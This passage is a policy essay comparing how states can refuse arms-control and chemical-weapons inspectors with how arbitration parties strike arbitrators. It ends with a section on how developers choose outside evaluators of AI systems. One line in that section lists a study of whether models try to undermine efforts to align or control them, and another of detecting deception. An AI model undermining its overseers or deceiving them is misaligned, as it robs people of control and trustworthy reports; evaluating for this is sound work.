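It also has a drawback, because the states most likely to make an accusation are often those with the most experts. If Ms Weber's own government requested the inspection, the team would lose her even if the inspected state did not object. This gives governments a reason to let an ally make the request.

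The exclusion is not complete under the test-ban treaty. The requesting state may propose an observer, who can come from the list of inspectors and can be one of its own nationals. The observer may make recommendations to the team throughout the inspection and talk to the requesting state's embassy, and the team must tell the observer what it finds. The inspected state can refuse the proposed observer within 12 hours of the Council's approval of the inspection, though it can no longer remove the inspectors.

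### Listed grounds in the missile treaties

Under the American–Soviet treaties, each side sent its own officials to inspect the other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It came into force in June 1988, and the two sides eliminated 2,692 missiles under it. According to International Information Programs, a US government information service, the United States carried out 851 inspections over 13 years, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540.

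The INF Treaty provided for two kinds of inspector. Most came at short notice and inspected a base for about a day. Others lived beside a missile factory for months and checked what came out. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes how thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 to watch a plant that had made American missiles, while Americans watched the Votkinsk plant near the Urals.

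The START treaty of 1991, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, kept the distinction and called the resident inspectors "monitors". Its inspection rules are in the *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*.

| | INF Treaty (1987) | START (1991) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the lists | Up to 200 short-notice inspectors and 200 resident inspectors | Up to 400 inspectors and 300 monitors |
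| Time to answer | 20 days | 20 days |
| Refusing a proposed short-notice inspector | No separate grounds, only those for removal | Criminal indictment, conviction or past expulsion |
| Refusing a proposed resident inspector or monitor | Any reason | Any reason |
| Removing somebody already accepted | A criminal offence, a sentence, past expulsion or a breach of the inspection rules | Indictment, conviction, past expulsion or a breach of the inspection rules |
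| Visa | Within 30 days, valid for at least 24 months | Within 30 days, valid for at least 24 months |

The INF Treaty let the inspected side remove any inspector it determined had "ever committed a criminal offense" on its territory, whether or not a court had been involved. START was slightly stricter, requiring an indictment or a conviction.

New START, which replaced START in 2011, has much the same list of grounds for removing an inspector whom the other side has already accepted, in Part Three of its *Annex on Inspection Activities*. The annex also has a milder remedy for misconduct. The officials escorting a team can complain to its leader, who must act to prevent it from happening again. If that does not settle the matter, both sides can put their versions in the inspection report.

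No treaty with these rules is in force between the United States and Russia today. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) records that the parties extended the treaty in February 2021 for the five years its text allowed, so it expired in February 2026. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

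To apply START to the example, suppose Ms Weber is an American missile engineer, since inspectors had to be citizens of the inspecting side. The United States notifies Russia of an inspection at least 16 hours before the team lands and includes her name in the notice. Russia may still object to her, but it has to give a reason, and lack of competence is not one of the permitted reasons. If she has no criminal record in Russia, has never been expelled and has followed the inspection rules, Russia has to admit her.

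A government willing to lie could do more harm under START than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under START, the inspected side decides for itself whether a listed ground for rejection exists. If Russia announced that a prosecutor had indicted a US inspector, the United States would have to recall her promptly, even if she had already landed. Unlike the Convention, START has no 30-day delay and no bar on late objections, so the United States could dispute the charge only after she had gone home. Expulsion is also a listed ground, and a government partly controls it because it can expel a foreigner without much explanation.

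Other rules made this kind of abuse less useful. For most types of short-notice inspection, the team named the site between four and 24 hours after its planned arrival, so Russia would have had to choose whom to remove before it knew what the team would inspect. The United States could also add up to 30 inspectors to its list every three weeks, which would have let it replace a removed specialist fairly quickly if it had another with the same expertise.

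Iran's two objections would have had different results under START's list of grounds. The 2023 removals had no listed ground, because Iran was objecting to the inspectors' governments. In August 2025 it objected to two inspectors who had taken pages of a document from Fordow, and it could have described this as a breach of the inspection rules.

### Why rivals could accept narrower grounds

Cold War enemies gave up more of the right to refuse inspectors than IAEA members did. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* partly explains why. It accepts narrow grounds for rejecting inspectors because they posed less of a spying risk than monitors, spent less time in the country and had less freedom to move around. The limits on the lists also helped by keeping the number of new names manageable for the FBI, which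 had to check the background of each Soviet candidate.

Reciprocity probably mattered as well, though the analysis does not mention it. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, so either could have used a broad right of rejection against the other's experts. If Moscow had rejected every American who understood missiles, Washington could have done the same to Soviet inspectors. A state under IAEA safeguards usually has no inspectors of its own to protect, so it loses nothing directly by keeping an open-ended right to reject the agency's, and the agency has no way to retaliate.

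A state inspected by an international body can object that an inspector is secretly loyal to his own government, as Iraq did about UNSCOM's Americans. Under START, each side's inspectors openly worked for their own government, so that objection would have excluded everyone on the list. Both sides instead limited what an inspector could learn. An INF team at a missile base had at most ten members and normally 24 hours, its escorts decided where it could travel, and the inspected side took the photographs.

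The rules for resident monitors suggest that this control over exposure mattered more than reciprocity. Inspection was as reciprocal at Votkinsk and in Utah as at the missile bases, yet both governments insisted on being able to refuse, for any reason, people who would live beside a missile factory for months or years. An IAEA inspector who returns to the same enrichment plant for a decade is arguably more like a resident monitor than a START inspector, which makes it harder to argue that the IAEA's members should simply accept the START list.

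Listed grounds for rejection are also harder to enforce when a treaty has many members. Under a two-party treaty, a state that invents a charge against an inspector risks the other state doing the same. In an organisation with nearly 200 members, a state could indict Ms Weber on invented evidence, and her own country might have no inspections of that state to threaten in return. The organisation would need somebody to judge whether the charge was genuine. A bar on late objections avoids this problem because enforcing it only requires comparing two dates.

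Reciprocity also stops working once one side no longer wants inspections. New START's inspections ended without either government having to reject an inspector. A treaty that lists the permitted grounds for rejection makes it harder for a state to choose its inspectors, but doesn't stop it from refusing inspections altogether.

### Refusing equipment

The same treaties have different rules for inspectors and their instruments, and an evaluator model could count as either. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the member states together approve a list of equipment. The inspected state may examine each item when it arrives, but it may exclude only items that do not match their approved description or lack the Secretariat's authentication. The test-ban treaty has a similar rule. A state that distrusts a type of instrument therefore cannot reject it alone and has to persuade the other members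 to keep it off the list.

START instead let the inspected side impound any item that it concluded could perform functions unconnected with the inspection. If the team leader disagreed, both sides recorded their views in a joint document, but the item stayed impounded unless the inspected side changed its mind.

Under START's test, a state could impound any general-purpose AI model sent as an evaluator, because such a model can do thousands of things unconnected with an inspection. Under the chemical weapons test, the model would only have to be the one the members had approved, which a technician could check by comparing the files. That would work as long as the members had already agreed on a model.

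## Syria's refusal of one chemical weapons expert

From 2021 to 2023 Syria kept one chemical weapons expert out of the country by refusing a visa. There is no sign that it used the Chemical Weapons Convention's formal procedure for rejecting inspectors. The inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), would not hold its regular talks in Damascus without the expert, so none took place for more than two and a half years.

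### The team that checked Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. New members must declare their chemical weapons and the places where they made or kept them. Syria declared 26 locations with 46 facilities (OPCW, 2025), and the chemicals it declared left the country for destruction in 2014.

In April 2014 the OPCW began sending a Declaration Assessment Team to check whether Syria's declaration was complete. In "rounds of consultations" in Damascus, the team questioned officials, interviewed people about open issues, visited sites, took samples and asked for documents. It had completed 24 rounds by February 2021. The American delegate told the Security Council in July 2022 that Syria had amended its declaration 17 times, and only after OPCW experts had found discrepancies (UN Security Council, *The situation in the Middle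 East*, 2022). Twenty issues were still open.

### From silence to refusal

On 30 April 2021 the OPCW proposed holding the 25th round from 18 May to 1 June. Syria answered neither the proposal nor the visa requests, and on 26 May the OPCW postponed the trip (OPCW 2021). Syria first replied on 16 August, 108 days after the proposal, and offered dates in October.

According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2021), Syria wrote on 3 September that it had not approved visas for all members of the team, and it later confirmed that it was refusing one person. The OPCW asked it to reconsider. On 23 September Syria repeated its refusal, and the OPCW replied the same day that it would not send the team.

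The OPCW described the person as the team's lead technical expert but did not name them. The expert had been to Syria more than 20 times in seven years.

Syria was also ignoring visa requests for the officers who ran the OPCW's Damascus office, though it had not rejected any of them. The unanswered requests left the office without OPCW staff for a total of three months between April and September 2021, which also disrupted the planning of other missions.

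### Why a visa refusal works as an objection

A state that refuses a visa breaks its duty to issue one but avoids the Convention's checks on objections: the 30-day delay, the bar on objecting after notice of an inspection, and the referral to the Executive Council. The refusal takes effect immediately, and the state can repeat it for every new mission. By July 2022, France's ambassador to the UN had counted six refusals.

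A formal objection might also have kept the expert out. If the ordinary rules had applied, an objection on 3 September 2021 would have taken effect on 3 October, about a week before the October round. But the OPCW could have replied that its letter of 25 August, saying the team was ready to come, already counted as notice.

Syria probably had no right to object to the expert. Security Council resolution 2118 of 2013 required it to accept personnel designated by the OPCW or the UN and to give them immediate and unfettered access. This put Syria in much the same position as Iraq after 1991. A formal objection would have openly conflicted with the resolution, whereas a visa refusal looked like a routine immigration decision. Syria's UN ambassador, Bassam Sabbagh, defended the refusal by saying that Syria granted visas under national procedures that applied to the staff of all international organisations,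 and that all but one member of the team had received one.

Syria's later conduct undermined this defence. When the OPCW proposed a smaller meeting in Beirut in 2022, Syria said it would attend only if the same expert stayed away. Nobody needed a Syrian visa to attend, so Syria was objecting to the expert personally.

### The case for staying away

The OPCW's stated reason was legal. It told Syria that the rules did not entitle it to select experts on the OPCW's behalf.

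Syria also had a practical reason to refuse the expert, though it mostly implied this by pointing to how often the expert had visited. Much of the team's work was comparing new answers with old ones. If a Syrian official changed his account of how much nerve agent a plant had made, an expert who had heard the first version would have noticed the contradiction sooner than a replacement working from notes.

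Giving way would also have set a precedent. Syria published no specific complaint against the expert, so the OPCW could not have known what kind of replacement Syria would accept, and Syria could have refused the replacement as soon as that person knew as much as the expert.

Syria's best argument was that the OPCW was giving up a whole team's work over one person. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Milad Atieh*, Atieh (2022) told the Executive Council that Syria would meet every other member of the team immediately, anywhere the OPCW liked. He asked why the OPCW did not replace the expert if its intentions were good, and whether it had nobody else. The question was reasonable, and the OPCW does not seem to have publicly claimed that nobody else could do the work.

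By staying away, the team missed about nine rounds of talks, judging by its earlier pace. It had held 24 rounds in just under seven years, or roughly one every three and a half months, and talks did not resume until late October 2023. This estimate is rough because the earlier rounds were unevenly spaced and the pandemic also restricted travel.

The timing was also bad. In July 2021 Syria reported that an attack the month before had damaged a former chemical weapons plant connected to an issue the team had just opened. It added that the attack had destroyed two chlorine cylinders linked to the 2018 chemical attack on the town of Douma. OPCW inspectors had examined the cylinders the previous November, about 60 kilometres from the plant, and had told Syria not to move them without written consent. The OPCW asked for an explanation but had no answer a year later.

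### Smaller missions and letters

The OPCW first invited Syrian officials to The Hague for three or four days in October 2021. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Ninety-Eighth Session* (2021) warned that interviews, site visits, sampling and access to documents would be impossible there. Neither that meeting nor the one proposed for Beirut took place.

In May 2022, Syria and the OPCW agreed to exchange letters for the time being. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, told the Executive Council that letters achieved less than visits (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2022). Syria's foreign minister also accepted that letters could not replace consultations. In February 2023, the OPCW was still waiting for documents that the team had been requesting since 2019 (OPCW, 2023).

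The OPCW then partly gave way. It sent some members of the team to Syria from 17 to 22 January 2023, without the lead expert, for what it called "limited in-country activities". It told Syria in advance that these would not include consultations, so it was still refusing to hold the formal rounds without the expert. A second reduced team went from 12 to 19 April. The OPCW (2023) reported that this team interviewed people, visited sites and took samples at two declared former chemical weapons sites, but that Syria again handed over none of the missing documents. The smaller missions therefore recovered part of the fieldwork but did not resolve the questions that depended on Syria's own records.

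On 9 October 2023, Syria agreed to a full round without conditions, which meant the OPCW could send every expert it considered necessary (OPCW, 2023). The 25th round ran from 30 October to 5 November. It is not clear why Syria changed its mind.

### What the governing bodies did

The OPCW's member states had used their strongest sanction before the visa dispute began. On 21 April 2021, nine days before the OPCW first proposed the 25th round, they suspended some of Syria's rights and privileges under the Convention. Syria had failed to meet demands the Executive Council made in July 2020, after chemical attacks in 2017. One demand was to resolve every open issue in its declaration, so Syria could not regain its rights without satisfying the team it was obstructing, but this does not seem to have made it comply any faster.

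Neither the Executive Council nor the full membership appears to have adopted a separate measure over the visa. Arias regularly reported the refusals, and the UN Security Council discussed them. Western governments condemned them, while China asked the OPCW to respect Syria's concerns and show flexibility. The Convention does not specify what the Executive Council should do about a refusal, so its members could hear repeated complaints without having to make a decision.

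### Syria's and Russia's defence

At the Security Council in July 2022, Albania's ambassador said that Syria wanted to choose its inspectors. Sabbagh denied this, saying Syria claimed only the right to accept or reject the people it dealt with, especially when it had information that some of them were biased. He said Syria had already explained its reasons, but he did not repeat them to the Council.

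Russia's delegate argued that any sovereign state could refuse to discuss confidential matters with a particular expert, and that the OPCW had turned the case into a matter of principle. He also blamed the OPCW for the delay. By his account, Arias had said in June 2021 that it was too hot to send the team that summer, and the OPCW had later declined to pay experts' travel costs for a meeting in The Hague. The heat might explain a few weeks of the delay, but the May trip had already failed because Syria did not answer the OPCW's letters.

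Russia's more serious argument was that Syria cooperated with the team voluntarily, and that the team's job was to help Syria write its declaration rather than to investigate. The team did begin as an initiative of the Director-General, which gives this argument some support. But the OPCW (2023) describes the team's original task as verifying that the declaration was accurate and complete, and the Executive Council later adopted decisions on that work. The Security Council also demanded access for all designated personnel, whatever their team.

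### Findings since December 2024

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Within days, Arias told the Executive Council that Syria had not declared its full programme (*Statement by the Director-General of the OPCW, Ambassador Fernando Arias*, 2024). The new authorities issued visas and gave the OPCW full access to sites and staff, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

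By July 2025, OPCW members had supplied information pointing to potentially more than 100 locations beyond the 26 Syria had declared. Inspectors still had to check these leads. According to a UN briefing in March 2026, at least two of the places inspectors had visited might be sites Syria should have declared, but fighting in the region had paused further visits (Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026)).

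In May 2026 an OPCW team found what the UN's disarmament chief called a "significant amount" of undeclared chemical weapons, materials and documents. The find included rockets of the type used at Ghouta in 2013, according to the UN's account of the Security Council meeting that followed. Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of assigning blame too quickly and asked for careful verification.

At the same meeting, Syria's delegate said his country had facilitated 32 visits to suspected sites. Even if each visit was to a different place, the visits would have covered at most about a quarter of the declared and suspected locations.

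By September 2026, the OPCW had confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor (2026), in *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*). Syria's state news agency reported in October that the country had handed over around 100,000 documents (Jeles (2026), in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). In November the agency reported that the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, had praised Syria's cooperation (Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

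### What the expert's absence explains

Little of Syria's concealment can be tied to its refusal of the expert. If the rockets date from around 2013, Syria was probably hiding them throughout the 24 rounds before the dispute, when the expert visited regularly. Those rounds exposed enough contradictions to force amendments to the declaration but did not uncover the rockets. Arias also told the Executive Council of a similar paralysis between June 2016 and April 2019, which he did not attribute to a visa refusal. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments and disarmament, likewise says the visa refusal only partly explains the delay to the 25th round.

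The return to full consultations in late 2023 did not produce a breakthrough either. Twenty issues were open in February 2023 and 19 in June 2025, though the OPCW may have closed some and opened others in between. Even with a cooperative government, inspectors took about 17 months after Assad's fall to find the weapons announced in May 2026. One more expert, working under a government that was hiding the weapons, probably would not have found them in 2021.

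The expert's absence more plausibly delayed answers to narrower questions. One was how much nerve agent Syria had made at a plant it had declared was never used for production. An experienced interviewer might have made more progress on this than a series of letters did, although nobody can show that now.

Throughout the dispute, the OPCW maintained that it could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete, and the finds of 2026 confirmed this. Accepting a replacement would also have been risky. Atieh said in 2022 that the OPCW had promised to settle some of the open issues as soon as the next round took place, and a less experienced team might have settled some of them wrongly.

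## How arbitration lets parties strike candidates without stalling the case

Syria and the OPCW disagreed about one expert for more than two years, and their formal talks stopped until they settled it. Parties to an arbitration also often disagree about who should decide their case, but the case goes ahead. Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties to a dispute agree to be bound by the decision of one or three arbitrators. Many parties choose it because they get a say in who decides, so arbitration institutions have to offer that say without letting either side use it to avoid a decision.

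### Challenges and strikes

A party can reject an arbitrator in two ways. In a challenge for cause, it gives a reason and a third party decides whether the reason is good enough. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokerage firms and runs arbitrations between them and their customers. According to FINRA's *How Parties Select Arbitrators*, the director of this service removes an arbitrator if it is reasonable to infer that he is biased or has an interest in the outcome. The bias must be "definite and capable of reasonable demonstration". Grounds for removal include being a client of one party, or having testified against a party as an expert witness in the past five years.

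A party may bring as many challenges as it likes, because each one has to convince someone else. Late challenges are harder to win. At JAMS, a large American arbitration provider, they must rest on information that the parties did not have when they selected the arbitrator. The other side has seven days to answer, and JAMS then decides, considering how serious the facts are and how much the decision would harm either party.

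A party can strike a candidate without giving a reason, and nobody reviews the strike. It may act on a hunch or because it dislikes the candidate's past rulings. In return, most American lists limit the number of strikes, and a party must use them before the appointment.

Under the ordinary IAEA agreement, a state's right to reject inspectors is like having unlimited strikes and no deadline for using them. Rejections on the grounds listed in the missile treaties look more like challenges for cause, except that the inspected side judged its own challenges.

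### Strike and rank, step by step

JAMS sets out the usual procedure in Rule 15 of its arbitration rules. If the parties cannot agree on a single arbitrator, JAMS sends them a list of at least five candidates with a short description of each one's background and experience. Each party has seven days to strike two names and rank the others in order of preference. JAMS then appoints the remaining candidate with the best combined ranking.

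JAMS treats a party that doesn't reply in time as having accepted every candidate on the list. A silent party therefore loses its say in the selection but doesn't delay the case, whereas under the older IAEA rule a state's silence keeps an inspector out. For a panel of three, JAMS lists at least ten candidates and lets each of the two parties strike three, so at least four remain. If any seats are still empty after this process, JAMS fills them itself.

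### An example with seven candidates

Suppose a warehouse roof collapses and the owner blames the builder. The arbitration institution sends them a list of seven candidates and lets each side strike three. Candidates A, B and C are structural engineers, D and E are construction lawyers, and F and G are retired judges who know little about buildings.

| Candidate | Owner's ranking | Builder's ranking | Total |
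|---|---|---|---|
| A (engineer) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B (engineer) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C (engineer) | 3 | Struck | – |
| D (lawyer) | Struck | 1 | – |
| E (lawyer) | 4 | Struck | – |
| F (judge) | Struck | 4 | – |
| G (judge) | Struck | Struck | – |

Two candidates remain here because both parties struck G, and the institution appoints B, who has the lower total. If the parties had struck six different people, only one candidate would have remained, and the institution would have appointed that person regardless of the rankings. If two parties can each strike *s* of *n* names, at least *n* − 2*s* names remain. Here that minimum is 7 − 6 = 1, so the parties cannot empty the list.

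Suppose the builder knows he used too little steel and expects any engineer to notice. He strikes the three engineers, A, B and C, and the owner cannot reverse those strikes. The owner's best reply is probably to strike both judges and the weaker lawyer, which leaves the other lawyer. The case starts on time, but with an arbitrator who knows less about steel than the engineers.

The builder's plan works only because he has enough strikes to remove every engineer on the list. If the list had a fourth engineer, at least one would remain after his strikes, and the owner would have no reason to strike that one. The institution that draws up the list can therefore protect expertise in a way the parties cannot. FINRA does some of this for the chair of a three-person panel by listing only people with chair training and experience of deciding cases, so everyone left after the strikes meets the same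 minimum standard.

### Strikes without a limit

FINRA's experience with unlimited strikes shows why the limit matters. Before 2007 the parties could strike as many names as they wanted, and together they often struck every name on a list. FINRA's computer then picked more arbitrators at random, and the parties could reject those only for cause. This history comes from *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2010), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, approved a later reform.

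In 2007 FINRA limited each party to four strikes on a list of eight. Two parties could still strike all eight names between them, but usually one or two names remained because the parties' strikes overlapped. If the appointed arbitrator then withdrew, often nobody was left to take over. In 2010 FINRA lengthened the lists to ten names, so that at least two would remain in any case with two parties.

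FINRA's system now seldom forces an arbitrator on the parties. FINRA (2026) counted 30,395 appointments in cases filed and closed between 2020 and 2025. About 90 percent came from the parties' first rankings, and in 342, or about 1 percent, the parties had to accept a randomly chosen arbitrator. The random share is low partly because FINRA had begun to offer a new list when the first one failed, and the parties chose another 1,122 arbitrators that way. Even if those had all been random appointments, the share would have been under 5 percent.

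FINRA has asked the SEC to make fresh lists the normal way to replace arbitrators where possible. If an arbitrator drops out more than 20 days before a hearing, the parties would get a list of five names, and each could strike two. With 10 to 20 days left, they would get a list of three, and each could strike one. At least one name would remain in both cases.

Limiting strikes guarantees that two parties leave at least one candidate on the list, but the guarantee fails when there are more parties. FINRA gives every separately represented party its own strikes on the first lists, so three parties with four strikes each can empty a list of ten. FINRA's proposed short lists would avoid this by requiring everyone on the same side to submit one joint ranking. JAMS treats people whose interests do not conflict as a single party.

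Some institutions don't limit how many candidates a party can strike. ICSID's *Number of Arbitrators and Method of Appointment* describes how ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, chooses a sole arbitrator under the UN's model arbitration rules. Each party gets the same list of at least three names and has 15 days to delete those it objects to and rank the rest. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) also generally lets the parties strike any names.

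These cases don't stall either, because someone can appoint an arbitrator if the list fails. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules (ICC, 2018), the chamber's own arbitration body has that power and may then use its discretion. An appointing body is a stronger safeguard against stalling than a limit on strikes, since it works even when the parties reject everyone, but the limit does more to keep the final choice with the parties. The ordinary IAEA agreement has neither.

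### What experiments say about strikes and rankings

A party may do better by striking candidates other than those it likes least. De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, analysed the problem mathematically and then tested it in a laboratory.

One procedure starts with an odd number of candidates. Each party strikes just under half and ranks the rest. If both parties are honest, no other candidate would suit both of them better, and neither gets anyone below the middle of its own ranking of the full list. With seven candidates, each party gets its fourth choice or better.

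However, a party can sometimes do better by misrepresenting its preferences. Suppose there are five candidates, and one party ranks them a, b, c, d, e while the other ranks them b, a, c, d, e. Honest parties would both strike d and e, and a lottery would decide between a and b. The first party can do better by striking b instead of d, because a then wins outright. But if the second party also acts strategically and strikes a instead of d, c gets the job, although both parties preferred a and b. De Clippel and colleagues proved that no procedure in which the parties choose at the same time can guarantee both good properties when they behave strategically.

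The same logic can protect an incompetent candidate. If everyone knows he is unqualified, each party may save its strike and rely on the other to remove him.

De Clippel and colleagues proposed "shortlisting" instead. One party shortlists just over half of the candidates (four out of seven), and the other appoints one of them. The second party sees the shortlist before choosing, so the two cannot strike each other's favourites by accident.

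They tested both procedures on 158 students at New York University, of whom 70 used strikes and rankings and 88 used shortlisting. In each of 40 rounds, the computer paired students at random to choose one of five options, each worth between nothing and $1 to each student. The students faced four combinations of preferences, for ten rounds each. In the table, a poor outcome lacked at least one of the two good properties.

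| The pair's preferences | Honest strikes and rankings | Poor outcomes, strike and rank | Poor outcomes, shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed only over the top two | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed over the top three, with the same second choice | 31% | 12% | 11% |
| Partly overlapping | 26% | 21% | 10% |

At most half of the students were honest, and the dishonest ones were mostly not choosing at random, since their strikes depended on what their opponents wanted. Shortlisting did better in every row, though the difference in the third row was too small to be statistically reliable. In that row, when the first student offered his own favourite and two options that both students disliked, the second sometimes picked one of the bad options, apparently to punish the first student's greed.

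Shortlisting raised a pair's total earnings by only 2 to 3 percent in the three settings where the students' interests were not completely opposed. The students also knew exactly what each option was worth to their opponents, whereas real parties have to guess. *Two Person Bargaining Mechanisms*, a later experiment with a closely related design, also found shortlisting highly efficient and simultaneous vetoes less so. But its data suggested that the student who drew up the shortlist gained an advantage as the players became more experienced, so parties would want to toss a coin for that role.

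De Clippel and colleagues also studied real cases between unions and public employers in New Jersey from 1985 to 1996. The two sides often struck the same names, which suggests they agreed that some candidates were bad. In 249 instances, the same employer ranked the same two arbitrators in two separate cases, with no new experience of either in between. Employers reversed the ranking about a third of the time, which could reflect strategy, though some may have changed their minds.

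### Strikes against a group

American lawyers can also strike people from a jury. They can challenge a prospective juror for cause, which the judge rules on, and they have a limited number of "peremptory" strikes that need no reason. Lawyers often base peremptory strikes on the kind of person the juror is. *Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that prosecutors disproportionately strike younger people and defence lawyers older ones, which leaves fewer of both on juries.

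When James Batson, a Black man, stood trial for burglary in Kentucky, the prosecutor struck all four Black people in the jury pool, and an all-white jury convicted him. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not strike jurors because of race. The judge must examine a disputed strike in three steps. First, the defence points to facts that suggest a racial motive, such as a pattern of strikes. The prosecutor then has to give a reason unrelated to race. Finally, the judge decides whether that reason is genuine. The court later extended the ban to defence lawyers and to strikes based on sex, but striking jurors for their age is generally legal.

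Critics say the rule is easy to evade because almost any reason will do at the second step. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), where the prosecutor had cited a juror's long hair and beard, the Supreme Court held that the reason need not be persuasive or even plausible at that point. The judge must then decide, usually with little evidence, whether the lawyer is lying about his motives. Justice Thurgood Marshall voted with the majority in *Batson* but predicted that discrimination would end only if courts abolished peremptory strikes. Arizona abolished them in 2022.

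Defendants who won in the Supreme Court often had unusual evidence. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the defence had obtained the prosecution's notes, which marked Black candidates with a "B". In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the state had tried the same man six times and struck 41 of the 42 Black candidates it could have. Judges do not always carry out even the third step properly. In *Pitchford v. Cain*, a Mississippi judge had accepted the prosecutor's reasons for striking four of five Black candidates without letting the defence argue that they were false. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in May 2026 that the defence must have that chance.

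States would probably evade a ban on refusing inspectors because of the inspectors' nationality in the same way. Iran could be open about its political motive in 2023 because its agreement gave it no reason to hide one. Under a rule like *Batson*, it could have found some fault with each inspector instead. A long record of refusals would help expose this, as it did in *Flowers*, but only if someone like a judge could overrule the state.

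Nationality is sometimes a fair reason to reject an inspector, such as one from the accusing state, though race is never a fair reason to reject a juror. Arbitration rules can likewise let a party reject people for their ties to one side. In larger investor cases, FINRA lets a party strike all ten candidates on the list of arbitrators with links to the financial industry, without explaining why, and then fills the seat from its other lists. This works because the struck arbitrators have an obvious connection to one side, and because FINRA has about 8,100 arbitrators to choose from.

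### Where the comparison with inspection fails

Both parties to an arbitration usually want a competent ruling, because they pay for the arbitrator's time and, in the case of a union and an employer, will have to work together under the result. This is why their strikes overlap. There are exceptions, such as the builder who put too little steel in his roof, but a state that is breaking an agreement always has reason to want an inspector who will miss the violation.

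Strikes produce a worse result when the inspected state is a violator. Suppose the inspectorate ranks seven inspectors by skill and the violator ranks them in the opposite order. The violator strikes the best three, the inspectorate strikes the worst three, and the fourth-best goes on the inspection. If only the state could strike, the inspectorate would still have to send its fourth choice. The loss is small if the seven are about equally good, but large if only the best three understand centrifuges.

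Competence also matters more in an inspection than in an arbitration. At the hearing about the roof, the owner can bring his own engineer to explain the steel to an arbitrator who knows nothing about it. Inspectors have to find the evidence themselves, and the only other people at the site usually work for the state or the plant.

Arbitral institutions can also proceed when a party refuses to take part. JAMS, for example, still appoints an arbitrator, who holds a hearing for the other side to prove its case, and courts will generally enforce the decision. An inspectorate, by contrast, can do little if the state stops its inspector at the border.

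The comparison can also be unfair to honest states, because an arbitrator sees mainly what the parties choose to show him, while an inspector sees much more. A state that receives more than a hundred inspectors over the years could have good grounds to distrust more than three of them. Under arbitration rules it would have to challenge the fourth for cause, and proving its suspicion might require it to reveal how its intelligence service learned about him.

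## Who chooses the evaluators of AI systems today

Arbitration rules give both sides some influence over the choice of arbitrator. When outsiders test an AI system today, one side usually chooses the tester alone, most often the developer. A developer that chooses its own testers has little need of a right to object, because it can decline to invite any it distrusts. Governments have also begun to run tests that developers do not control, and the European Union now has written rules for such tests.

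### Testers whom the developer invites

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company take in "embedded evaluators", outside teams with lasting access much like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. But those supervisors work for the regulator, whereas Anthropic picked its own evaluators.

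Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains what the company looks for in evaluators. They need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, and independence, so they should not own shares in the company or depend on it. For now, Anthropic itself decides who meets these conditions. It started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

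OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The published terms vary. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes Anthropic's arrangement, while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of OpenAI's.

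| Tester | Company | Size or length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | The risks of Anthropic's models and its safety practices |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |

The company that invites a tester can also limit what the tester sees and publishes. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to black out some sensitive findings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice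 of testers but concluded that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge.

OpenAI has published the four areas it wants assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A state with this much influence over the IAEA would have little need to reject inspectors.

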